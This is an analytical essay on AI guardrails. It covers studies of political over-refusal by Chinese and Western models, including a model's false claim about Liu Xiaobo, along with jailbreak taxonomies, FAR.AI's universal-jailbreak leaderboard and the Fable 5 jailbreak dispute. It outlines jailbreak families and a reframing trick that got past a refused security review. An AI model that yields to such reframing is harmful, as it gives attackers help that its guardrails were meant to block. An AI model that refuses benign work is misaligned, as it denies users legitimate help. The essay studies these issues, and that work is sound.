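There are good reasons to measure capability gain independently and repeatedly. The developer is measuring the power of its own product, which it has commercial reasons to advertise. The comparison goes out of date whenever a rival releases an equally capable model with fewer guardrails. Jailbreaking can also make a model worse at the task, as it did with Claude Opus 4's answers to hard science questions. These problems don't show that the gain is zero. Anthropic says it may move activities between its allowed and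 blocked categories over time.

Hartford's knife analogy is the main objection to making developers responsible, since nobody sues a knife maker over what someone does with the knife. A hosted model differs from a knife because it runs on the vendor's computers, where the vendor can monitor and interrupt it. The analogy fits a downloaded model better, because the developer can no longer see how it is used.

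Holding developers responsible for harmful output gives them a reason to refuse harmless requests, which should concern supporters of the security view more than the knife comparison does. Liu and colleagues point to the legal idea of collateral censorship, in which a company that is liable for harmful material it lets through, but not for harmless material it blocks, will block too much. Hartford observes that refusals give a company political, legal and PR protection. One remedy would be to hold developers responsible for bad refusals too. The Oversight Board takes this approach, citing the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, under which companies should address the harm their products do to free expression along with other harms.

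One objection to the premise about openness is that nobody may ever fix jailbreaks completely, so waiting for a fix before disclosing them could mean waiting forever. An embargo with a set end date mostly meets this objection. Pliny's circle prefers a different approach. BT6, the hacker collective he appeared with on the podcast Latent Space, lists radical transparency among its values.

The censorship and security views of guardrails can be partly reconciled, because a developer can publish a guardrail's rules without publishing a way around the mechanism that enforces them. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues accept that details of how a developer trained a model to block harmful content can help jailbreakers, but they still want the rules to be much clearer.

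### Whom a guardrail protects

A guardrail may protect third parties, the user, the company's reputation or a government. Both arguments are about guardrails in general, but their strength differs greatly depending on what the guardrail protects.

The security argument describes guardrails that protect third parties, such as the block on ransomware. Critics mostly accept these guardrails in principle but complain about errors.

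Other guardrails protect users from themselves, as when a model declines to describe methods of self-harm. Few people object to that, but the same motive can turn paternalistic. The Oversight Board collected 232 answers in which models said there was no good reason to protest against the authorities in countries that punish criticism, and 57% of the accompanying rationales mentioned "risk". For countries that allow criticism, the figure was 12% of 145 answers. A protester in Bangkok may face real danger. Someone who wants to demonstrate in Brisbane about events in Saudi Arabia doesn't face the same one. (A model's stated reasons aren't reliable evidence of why it answered as it did, which the Board also says.)

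A company's concern for its reputation can explain refusals that otherwise look arbitrary. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to all 24 of the think tank's requests for arguments on a controversial topic, but to only 58% of the 40 requests for Facebook posts. The ideas were much the same, but other people will see a post and may trace it back to the company's product. A more generous explanation is that the developer fears its model will flood social media with propaganda, in which case the guardrail protects third parties. The refusals alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

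Guardrails that protect a government are censorship even in Pan and Xu's narrow sense if the government required them. It is often hard to establish whether it did.

### Political refusals

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Companies whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register before launch. According to CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, 611 services had registered by November 2025.

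Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, each in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the time. The five models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time, with the highest rate coming from an "uncensored" version of Llama 2. One Chinese model also gave false information, describing Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

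Pan and Xu checked whether Chinese models differed because their developers had less money or different training data. The gap shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which a general lack of ability wouldn't explain. Switching from Chinese to English also changed the refusal rate much less than switching from a Chinese developer to a foreign one. ChatGLM, which had the lowest refusal rate of the four Chinese models, was the only one released before the rules took effect. These results are consistent with government pressure, but a single early model is weak evidence, and Pan and Xu say their comparison doesn't establish cause.

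Liu and colleagues looked more closely at what triggers refusals by changing one detail of a request at a time. They asked ten models for the same political help, set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Chinese-developed models refused far more often when the setting was China. Their refusals also depended more strongly on whether a request would help people organise than on whether it criticised the government, and they resisted helping with even peaceful pro-government rallies. Political scientists have found the same priority in Chinese social media censorship, which tolerates a fair amount of complaint but suppresses coordination.

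However, the models were less selective than the human system and also refused some plain criticism. A state has reasons to let people complain, since complaints reveal corrupt officials, but a developer worried about compliance has no such reason. Liu and colleagues also found that the models that refused most weren't the hardest to jailbreak.

Where the restriction sits matters a good deal to users outside China, because a filter on the vendor's servers affects only people who use that service, while a refusal trained into the model stays in every downloaded copy. The difference between China and other settings appeared even in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, though the experiment couldn't separate the effects of server filters from those of training. Trained refusals of this kind are probably the best case for Hartford's project, since removing a downloaded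 model's reluctance to discuss the Tiananmen massacre endangers nobody.

Western models show a weaker version of the pattern. In March 2026 the Oversight Board sent requests from Australia to ten models from six companies, asking for protest flyers and satirical poems about the authorities in ten places. The models refused 14% of requests about places with permissive speech laws and 34% of those about places that punish criticism of rulers. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rates were 16% and 59%. The model wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and none of the five against Xi Jinping. In one refusal, it claimed that it couldn't write such a flyer about "any other political leader".

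The Board calls this possible "censorship-by-proxy" and says it can't determine the cause. Its figures are evidence against a deliberate policy, at least at Google. Gemini 3 Pro refused 1% of requests about permissive places and 30% about restrictive ones, while Gemini 3 Flash, also from Google, refused none. Taiwan also doesn't fit censorship-by-proxy well, because it has strong protections for speech but still drew the fifth-highest refusal rate. Some models may be reacting to topics that look sensitive in their training data rather than to any law.

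Refusal counts can also mislead in other ways. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) notes that its method sometimes counted a model as refusing when it had only said it didn't know the politician. Counting refusals also misses slanted answers. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Neither model comes from a Chinese company, and state media in the training data could produce such a slant without any guardrail.

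A US executive order of July 2025 allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and "neutral, nonpartisan tools" (Federal Register, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, 2025). One of the order's examples of a failure is a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures. Trump said at the signing that Americans don't want "woke Marxist lunacy" in their models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

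The order is much weaker than the Chinese rules. It covers only government purchases, and it instructs officials to let vendors satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing their system prompts or specifications. But a vendor that breaks the contract terms and fails to correct the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model. The order also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", both contested ideas, among the concepts it associates with ideological distortion. A company that wants federal business therefore has a reason to be careful with both. Anyone who dislikes governments influencing what models say should probably count the order as influence, even if they agree with its aim.

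### Four requests

Suppose a student in Melbourne asks for a flyer criticising the King of Thailand. The security argument hardly applies, because the flyer gives nobody a dangerous skill. It would apply more to a call to kill him, and models in the Board's study refused requests involving violence at nearly the same rate whether the country allowed criticism (94%) or punished it (92%). Researchers can measure whether a model treats the Thai king like the British one, but not whether a company should write political flyers at all. GPT-5.2 refused 23% of critical requests about permissive countries and 24% about restrictive ones. A user might find that annoying, but a consistent refusal rate is easier to defend than one that rises when a ruler's laws are harsher.

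AI companies have different policies on helping a novelist write a brutal murder scene. xAI warns users that its service may respond with sexual situations or violence if they steer it there. Google prohibits sexually explicit and violent activities but says it may make exceptions on artistic grounds, without explaining how it decides. Hartford gives the example of *Game of Thrones*, and he is right that its murders harm no one. Whether a company wants to produce such scenes is a matter of taste and reputation, so the dispute is mostly over who may decide. The company's choice matters less as long as other models will write these scenes.

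The novelist's claim has two exceptions. The first is child exploitation material, which Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt exclude from what they defend. The second is working instructions for something harmful, such as a weapon, because a reader can copy them out of the book and use them even if a fictional character recites them.

The hardest case for both arguments is a programmer who runs a small online shop and asks Fable 5 to look for flaws in her own code. Anthropic's rules allow the model to help her write secure code and fix flaws she already knows about. Searching for flaws that other models could find counts as low-risk, but Anthropic still blocks a large fraction of these requests as part of its safety margin, which is larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The model shouldn't find flaws that only leading experts would spot, or write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. She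 might reasonably complain that the model won't look for the flaw she most needs to know about.

Much of this disagreement is factual. It depends on how often the classifier blocks people like the shopkeeper and whether an attacker could get the same result from another tool. Better evidence on either point should sway a reasonable person on either side. But the two sides could agree on these facts and still disagree about how many blocked shopkeepers are acceptable for each attack stopped.

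Anthropic says it expects to keep blocking the riskier work until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors". Such limits would reduce the errors, but somebody would have to decide who counts as a good actor. A bank's security team can probably prove its credentials more easily than she can. The US government used nationality as the criterion when it limited access to Fable 5 in June 2026.

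The last request concerns a pathogen. A biology student who asks why a bird flu virus rarely spreads between people should get a textbook answer, and a refusal would protect nobody. Nobody quoted here argues that a public chatbot should explain how to change that in a laboratory, and even Hartford's argument would cover only a model on a private computer. Requests for help with an experiment that has gone wrong fall between these two cases. Honest laboratory workers need such help all the time, but it could also be just what an unskilled attacker lacks.

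For those requests, the main dispute is over how much a model adds to what a person could already do. A good test would give beginners safe stand-ins for the dangerous work and compare those who have a model with those who have only a search engine and a library. Publishing the full results would be risky, however, because the answers that helped the beginners most would also help an attacker. Outsiders therefore have to rely partly on the developer, or on a government institute that has seen the details, and people who distrust both have no easy way to check.

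## Sorting jailbreaks by technique, breadth and harm

A company that receives a jailbreak report needs to know how the technique works, how many kinds of forbidden request it gets the model to answer, and how dangerous the answers are. The technique helps engineers decide which defence to repair, the breadth shows how much an attacker could do with one finding, and the type of harm helps determine how quickly the company should act. After sorting the jailbreak this way, the company can try to combine these judgements into a severity score.

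### Families of technique

In February 2026 MLCommons, a consortium that produces benchmarks for AI systems, published version 0.7 of its work on jailbreaks. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, divide the techniques into four families:

- Perturbation changes the spelling or wording of a request but keeps its meaning.
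- Encoding abuse puts the request into a code or an unusual format.
- Overt carriers openly tell the model to drop its rules, or give it a role in which the rules supposedly don't apply.
- Composition and ordering relies on the arrangement of a message, such as harmless text around a harmful core.

Maple and colleagues designed these families for a benchmark, so each prompt has to belong to exactly one family. Without fixed families, a model could seem to improve only because the new test had fewer of the attacks it handles badly. Developers can also learn more from results by family than from a single score. A model that resists role-play but answers encoded requests probably needs a filter that can decode them.

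Because of this rule, the taxonomy leaves out prompts that mix techniques when none clearly dominates. It also covers only single-message attacks, so it excludes gradual escalation over several exchanges. Maple and colleagues compare their taxonomy with eight earlier ones and conclude that only theirs meets all six of their requirements, which is unsurprising because they wrote the requirements with their own benchmark in mind.

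0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI, sorts the individual jailbreaks reported to it into categories, then strategies, then techniques, and names each published finding after a tactic. One list of its disclosures has 29 jailbreaks and two prompt injections. All but one of the jailbreaks affect multiple models, so 0DIN evidently counts a tactic that works on several companies' products as one finding. Four of the titles refer to forensic work, but the titles don't show whether these are four techniques or four versions of one excuse.

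The general security catalogues are less helpful here because they deal mainly with prompt injection. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, put prompt injection first on its 2025 list for language models and described jailbreaking as a form of it. Maple and colleagues likewise call jailbreaks a special case of prompt injection that aims only to evade safety policy. But they find OWASP's categories too coarse for testing because the list sorts by outcome, so two very different techniques can get the same label.

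MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has separate entries for jailbreaks and prompt injection. The closest entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list of types of software flaw, is CWE-1427. It covers products that build prompts in a way that lets a model treat outside text as the developer's instructions, which is close to Willison's definition of prompt injection. CWE-1427 fits many jailbreaks poorly, because a jailbreak can get a model to help with ransomware even when the model correctly identifies the request as the user's. Anyone who adds up "prompt injection" reports from different catalogues may therefore be counting jailbreaks by users together with attacks that target them.

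### Minor, narrow and universal

Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by how far they get past its classifiers. A minor jailbreak only gets answers to requests that fall in the safety margin and are probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and Anthropic considers most of these low to moderate in severity. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. On 30 June 2026 the company said that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far was minor, and that nobody had found a universal one.

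These labels combine breadth and harm, so they don't form a single scale. A minor jailbreak and a narrow harmful one can be equally narrow and differ only in what they unlock. A technique that unlocked everything in the safety margin would be broad but still minor. A narrow jailbreak that gave one working route to a pathogen would be much worse than a universal jailbreak for swearing. Earlier in June, Anthropic had described the government's evidence against Fable 5 as pointing to a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", which describes the jailbreak's breadth but not its harm.

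Whether a prompt counts as a minor jailbreak also depends on which requests the developer chooses to block. Fable 5 has an unusually large safety margin, so a prompt that gets it to look for an ordinary software bug can count as a minor jailbreak. A model with a smaller margin might have answered the same request without a jailbreak.

The word "universal" has several meanings too. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK's AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) uses it for jailbreaks that let a user carry out a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model. He contrasts this with getting a model to say something toxic once. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the test requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons, even if it is useless in every other domain.

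### Sorting by harm

The usual categories of harm are CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and ordinary content policy violations, such as hate speech and sexual material. These categories are largely independent of technique. Maple and colleagues separate "attacks" from "hazards" because one technique can produce several kinds of harmful content and several techniques can produce the same kind. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) sorts by both technique and harm, reporting tests of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack and 7,826 requests in ten categories of harm.

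Developers defend some of these areas much better than others. Davies reported that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful content. He attributes the difference to companies' investment in guardrails for a small set of dangerous requests. This difference helps explain why public claims about jailbreaks conflict, since a company can truthfully report strong protection against biological misuse even if people can get toxic answers from the same model.

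This makes it harder to demonstrate a serious jailbreak safely, because getting a model to tell an offensive joke may show only that its weaker guardrails failed. To show that the technique matters, a researcher probably has to try it on a request that is better guarded against, and the vendor may need to supply a harmless substitute for that request.

Davies acknowledges that his times are rough. They date from 2025 and depend on his team's skill and on which attacks it already knew. Still, a thirtyfold gap within the same model is large enough that a jailbreak report should always state which kind of harm the finder tested.

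### What counts as one jailbreak

Suppose a researcher writes a prompt that combines a fictional setting, a false claim of authority and an encoding, and the model gives a forbidden answer. She then swaps in a different encoding, and the prompt still works. She has two working prompts but arguably one technique. If other people had already published each part, a strict bounty panel might say she has found nothing new.

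FAR.AI faced this problem when it ranked the guardrails of leading models in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call a single technique a primitive, a combination of primitives a composite, and a composite with fixed wording and settings a variant. They assembled 67 primitives, mostly by adapting ideas from public papers, code and forums, and added a few of their own. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, and the others strengthen, disguise or follow up on it. The primitives can be combined into more than 100 million variants.

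Timm and colleagues tested 1,500 jailbreak variants in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. A program assembled 1,000 of the variants at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. To save money, they first tried each variant on eight requests per domain and dropped it if fewer than half worked. The remaining variants had to pass the same test on 24 new requests. Those that passed were tried on the domain's full set of 72 requests. A variant counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 in any one domain.

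Three automated judges decided whether an answer counted as a successful jailbreak. The model had to comply, address the attacker's actual goal and supply at least half of the harmful details on a checklist. An older method was to check whether the answer began by offering to help. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a write-up of an interview with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, that method no longer works because OpenAI trains its models to respond helpfully while leaving out the dangerous part.

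The results differed enormously between models:

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random variants | Universal, of 500 expert variants | Total | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The totals depend heavily on how the variants were chosen. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's variants were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. If the expert had designed 1,000 variants with the same success rate, Grok's total would have been 833 instead of 448. If the random sample is roughly representative, more than six million of the possible variants would work. So the total from one test is not a count of the vulnerabilities that Grok's developer has to fix.

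Counting by technique, with each primitive as one jailbreak, gives much smaller numbers. The expert divided the 500 variants evenly among the 23 primitives that carry the request, or about 22 each. Grok 4.5's 385 successes must therefore come from between 18 and 23 primitives, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 231 from between 11 and 23.

But counting these primitives may attribute a jailbreak's success to the wrong part of it. The random variants also used all 23 primitives about equally, so the gap between 6.3% and 77% must come mostly from what the expert added to the primitives. Any scheme that files each prompt under one main technique, as the MLCommons taxonomy does, has the same problem, because a developer could study that technique closely and miss the addition that made it work.

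### Merging near duplicates

Timm and colleagues' formula discounts variants that resemble each other. They calculate the overlap between two variants by dividing the number of primitives they share by the number that appear in either, ignoring any that every variant contains. If one variant uses primitives A, B and C and another uses B, C and D, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. For *n* equally successful variants with an average overlap of *r*, the effective number of distinct jailbreaks is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

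Ten jailbreaks with an average overlap of 0.5 would count as about 1.8 jailbreaks. With an assumed average overlap of 0.3, which is not FAR.AI's figure, 448 jailbreaks would count as about 3.3, and finding thousands more of the same sort would barely change the result. This method probably discounts overlap too heavily to guide repairs, since two variants that share half their parts may still need different fixes.

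For a vendor, the best way to count flaws may be by the fix they require. If one change to a classifier stops 300 variants, the vendor can reasonably treat them as one flaw. But it learns this only after making the change, and a bounty panel has to decide whether a report is a duplicate well before then.

Timm and colleagues apply their discount for near duplicates to a second set of cost estimates but not to the totals. They calculate the headline costs by dividing the money they spent by the number of jailbreaks they found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain and calls cyber the model's weakest domain. The second estimate, which also includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable, is $206. That makes cyber the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke. The models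 stay in the same order under both methods, so the ranking of models seems to depend less on the method than the ranking of domains does.

### Changing the threshold

A stricter threshold could only reduce the totals, but the automated judges' mistakes would cause part of the reduction. When Timm and colleagues compared these judges with human reviewers, the judges missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly accepted 2.3% of failures. If they missed that share of every jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak that worked on all requests would score about 76%, which is just above FAR.AI's threshold but would usually miss a threshold of 90%.

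The judges did worst in biology, where they missed a third of real successes, so a perfect jailbreak would score about 67% and not count as universal. This may partly explain why Grok 4.5 had no universal biological jailbreak, but it can't be the whole explanation, because ten of the expert's variants were universal in biology on the older Grok 4.3. The best jailbreaks may also produce clearer answers that the judges rarely miss. Either way, FAR.AI overstated the result when it announced that $58 bought an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain.

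Timm and colleagues recalculated their costs with thresholds from 60% to 90%, and the order of the models didn't change. But they didn't design the test to measure occasional success. A variant that works on 40% of requests adds nothing to the total, although it might be enough for an attacker who needs only one answer.

For the same reason, the zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't mean that these models refused every request. Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random attempts suggests, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of variants would qualify, but that could still be up to about 300,000 of the 100 million variants. The $14,200 figure comes from the same kind of calculation and is a lower limit on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by this method, if one exists. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which Timm and colleagues expect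 to work better against the strongest guardrails. It tested Fable 5 in mid-July, after Anthropic had added the new classifier, so the zero doesn't apply to the version whose guardrails Amazon's researchers got past in June.

The exact totals matter less for FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which it published with the leaderboard. Under this standard, no known or easily found jailbreak of the tested kinds should reliably get a model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A single reliable jailbreak is enough to fail, so Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would fail even if duplicates were merged very strictly. Passing doesn't show that a model is secure, and FAR.AI calls the standard a floor because several developers already use defences that meet it.

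All four companies have released or announced newer models since July, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.6, and the July figures may not apply to them. The expert found universal biological jailbreaks in Grok 4.3 but none in Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, the expert found at least as many universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3.

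## The dispute over the Claude Fable 5 jailbreak

The jailbreak that led to the shutdown of Fable 5 was minor on Anthropic's scale, but David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, treated it as a way to operate a cyberweapon. Anthropic and Sacks were describing the same report by Amazon researchers, which very few outsiders have read.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* that Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection. US officials had also helped test the guardrails before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

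The jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 soon after its release. He said he had used several AI agents to get useful material on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, and posted screenshots. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that he had got around the model's own refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models, but hadn't disabled the separate classifiers. It said that some of his examples didn't come from Fable 5 and the others contained only public information.

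The government acted on a different finding, in which Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's guardrails. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Fortune (2026) that the company promptly notified Anthropic. By their account, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Axios' sources describe a broader effort, in which Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share the report and at least five other companies also called by Friday morning. Axios didn't name the other companies or describe their concerns.

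The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the finding. The NSA replied that Fable 5's guardrails could indeed be removed, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026). On Friday officials pressed Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic did not take them down, and the export control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

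US export controls treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Nolan (2026) writes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the US government had never before used such controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Nationality was a strange criterion for this problem, because a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal. Under the order, American criminals could have kept their access if Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality.

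Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the reported technique. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, while Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5.

### What the Amazon researchers found

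Anthropic says the researchers' prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and that in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Much of the other public detail comes from Katie Moussouris, who designed some of the first bug bounties and runs the consultancy Luta Security. Anthropic gave her a copy of the report before the government acted.

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with flaws already in the CVE catalogue and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a plain request for a security review but complied when the researchers presented the work as ordinary repairs. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the patches. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the report described no new flaws in real software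 (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026).

Anthropic and Moussouris give slightly different accounts of the exploit. Anthropic says the model wrote the demonstration. Moussouris says people made test scripts from the model's output, and that those scripts could become a proof of concept, a small program that triggers a flaw to show it is real. The difference matters because Anthropic's rules are stricter about writing exploits than about finding ordinary bugs.

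Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, thought the proof of concept was what had alarmed the White House. He explained in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that such code can give an attacker a blueprint but also helps security teams understand what they have to protect. He said only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous chain of attacks. He added that nobody could hand Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and have it find every security bug, and that Amazon wasn't claiming otherwise.

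Anthropic repeated the tasks with other models. It reports that many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws. For the exploit, it tested those three, GPT-5.4 and four more Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7). All eight produced the same demonstration as Fable 5.

### Whether Anthropic refused to act

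The day after the shutdown, Sacks wrote on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration "reluctantly" issued the controls. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) adds that Sacks accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety after it had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. Sacks introduced his account as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so at least some of it is second-hand.

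Unnamed officials said Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the model, according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". Anthropic's source told Axios that the government set its deadline without giving any details of the threat.

These accounts are mostly compatible. Amodei declined to withdraw Fable 5 that afternoon, which officials could fairly call a refusal. But the offer to fix the problem instead was of little use with a 90-minute deadline, since the government lifted the controls only after 18 days of talks and a new classifier. Anthropic also told officials that the finding didn't show a flaw in its safety systems, so it may have thought no urgent fix was needed.

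It is harder to establish how much Anthropic knew. On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic said the government had provided only verbal evidence. It had also reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the directive, so it probably understood the technique, even if it didn't know why officials considered it so dangerous. Kahn (2026), an editor at Fortune, wrote that it was unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. That date would help show whether Anthropic failed to act on a warning or had too little time to review it.

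Anthropic's attitude seems to have mattered too. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, rather than dismiss the finding as isolated. Willison quotes a later Axios report in which a similar source said the solution might be an "attitude fix" that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy". Other vendors can't test a model against that standard before release.

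Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported another possible motive. A person familiar with the matter told him the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. He couldn't establish which group it was, how it gained access or how the White House knew. Anthropic said officials never raised the suspected access in their conversations about the jailbreak.

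A China-linked group that already had Mythos wouldn't need to jailbreak Fable 5, and a better classifier on Fable 5 wouldn't keep it out of Mythos. Nolan describes the Semafor report differently, saying the group was suspected of using the jailbreak Amazon found. That version would explain the order better, but there is no more public evidence for it.

### The security experts' letter

Stamos organised an open letter asking the administration to lift the controls. It went to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, on Sunday 14 June, according to SC Media. More than 40 people had signed by that evening, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. Two days later, Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 signatories.

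The signatories argued that Fable 5 wasn't uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws, and they listed mostly the same rival models as Anthropic. They also objected to the procedure. Defense One (2026) reports that they wanted AI rules to be made democratically and enforced transparently, with "appropriate time" for companies to fix a problem.

The letter's case is in some tension with itself. The signatories said the order had taken "the best models" away from defenders, which would be a small loss if other models were just as good. The claims are consistent only if rivals match Fable 5 on the tasks in the Amazon report but are worse at other defensive work. That may well be true, but then the letter's argument about rival models covers only what Amazon tested, and officials were worried about what else Fable 5 could do.

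Moussouris also signed the letter, and she wrote that her colleagues hadn't yet read the paper. The letter is therefore good evidence of how much security professionals value these models, but weaker evidence about the finding.

Moussouris had a more specific reason to distrust export controls. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries, added controls on "intrusion software" that were worded so broadly that they covered vulnerability disclosure and the response to ongoing attacks. She served on the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions. Her example shows that a rule aimed at attackers can hinder defenders, though the Fable 5 order was narrower, naming two products, and the government reversed it in under three weeks.

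### Whether a request for repairs can be a jailbreak

Moussouris says the technique wasn't a guardrail bypass. Defenders need a model to fix flaws, explain the fixes and write tests to confirm they work, and she considers this the most valuable thing a model can do for them. Willison (2026) quotes a passage from *The Atlantic* in which Moussouris calls the behaviour "the model working as intended".

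A jailbreak usually means getting past a guardrail, whatever the user's motive. Fable 5 refused a task when the researchers asked directly, then did much of it when they asked another way. By her own account, they were trying to get past the guardrails. Her complaint is really that the guardrail shouldn't have been there, but getting past it was still a jailbreak by the usual definition, even if an honest programmer might send the same request.

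Anthropic distinguishes between fixing known flaws and searching for unknown ones, but a request for repairs can involve either. To patch a flaw nobody has pointed out, the model must first find it, and Kahn notes that an attacker could use the same process to spot vulnerabilities. Even if the model doesn't say where the flaw is, an attacker can find it by comparing the old code with the patched code. Anyone can obtain open-source code to submit.

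Anthropic's own use of the word "jailbreak" also changed. When it answered Pliny, it said a true jailbreak had to get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with a high-risk activity. As Anthropic describes it, the Amazon finding would not meet that definition, yet the company later called it a narrow jailbreak and then a minor one.

If the definition of a jailbreak requires serious harm, a vendor can say that nothing happened when somebody gets past a guardrail. Under the broader definition, an official can hear the word "jailbreak" and assume the worst. Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed severity scale and began drafting one with Amazon and other companies.

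### What to compare the output with

Anthropic and the letter's signatories compared Fable 5's output with that of other models. If a much weaker model can write the same exploit, the jailbreak did not make an attacker more capable, and removing Fable 5 would protect nobody from that exploit.

The administration seems to have compared the models instead. An official told Axios that other models weren't the same kind of threat because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, the Amazon report was alarming because only the guardrails separated the public from Mythos, and someone had got past them within days. Sacks argued similarly that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious.

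Amazon's tests, as Moussouris describes them, can't settle this disagreement. Even Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit, so the task was too easy to show what the same technique might get from a stronger model. Anthropic says the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", which could mean that the remaining guardrails held or that nobody had asked for anything harder.

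A better test would use the same technique on flaws that Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't. If Fable 5 found them, the administration's alarm would have been justified. If the classifiers stopped the model, Anthropic's description of the jailbreak as narrow would be much more convincing. The government may have run such a test before 12 June, or with Anthropic afterwards, but neither has published one.

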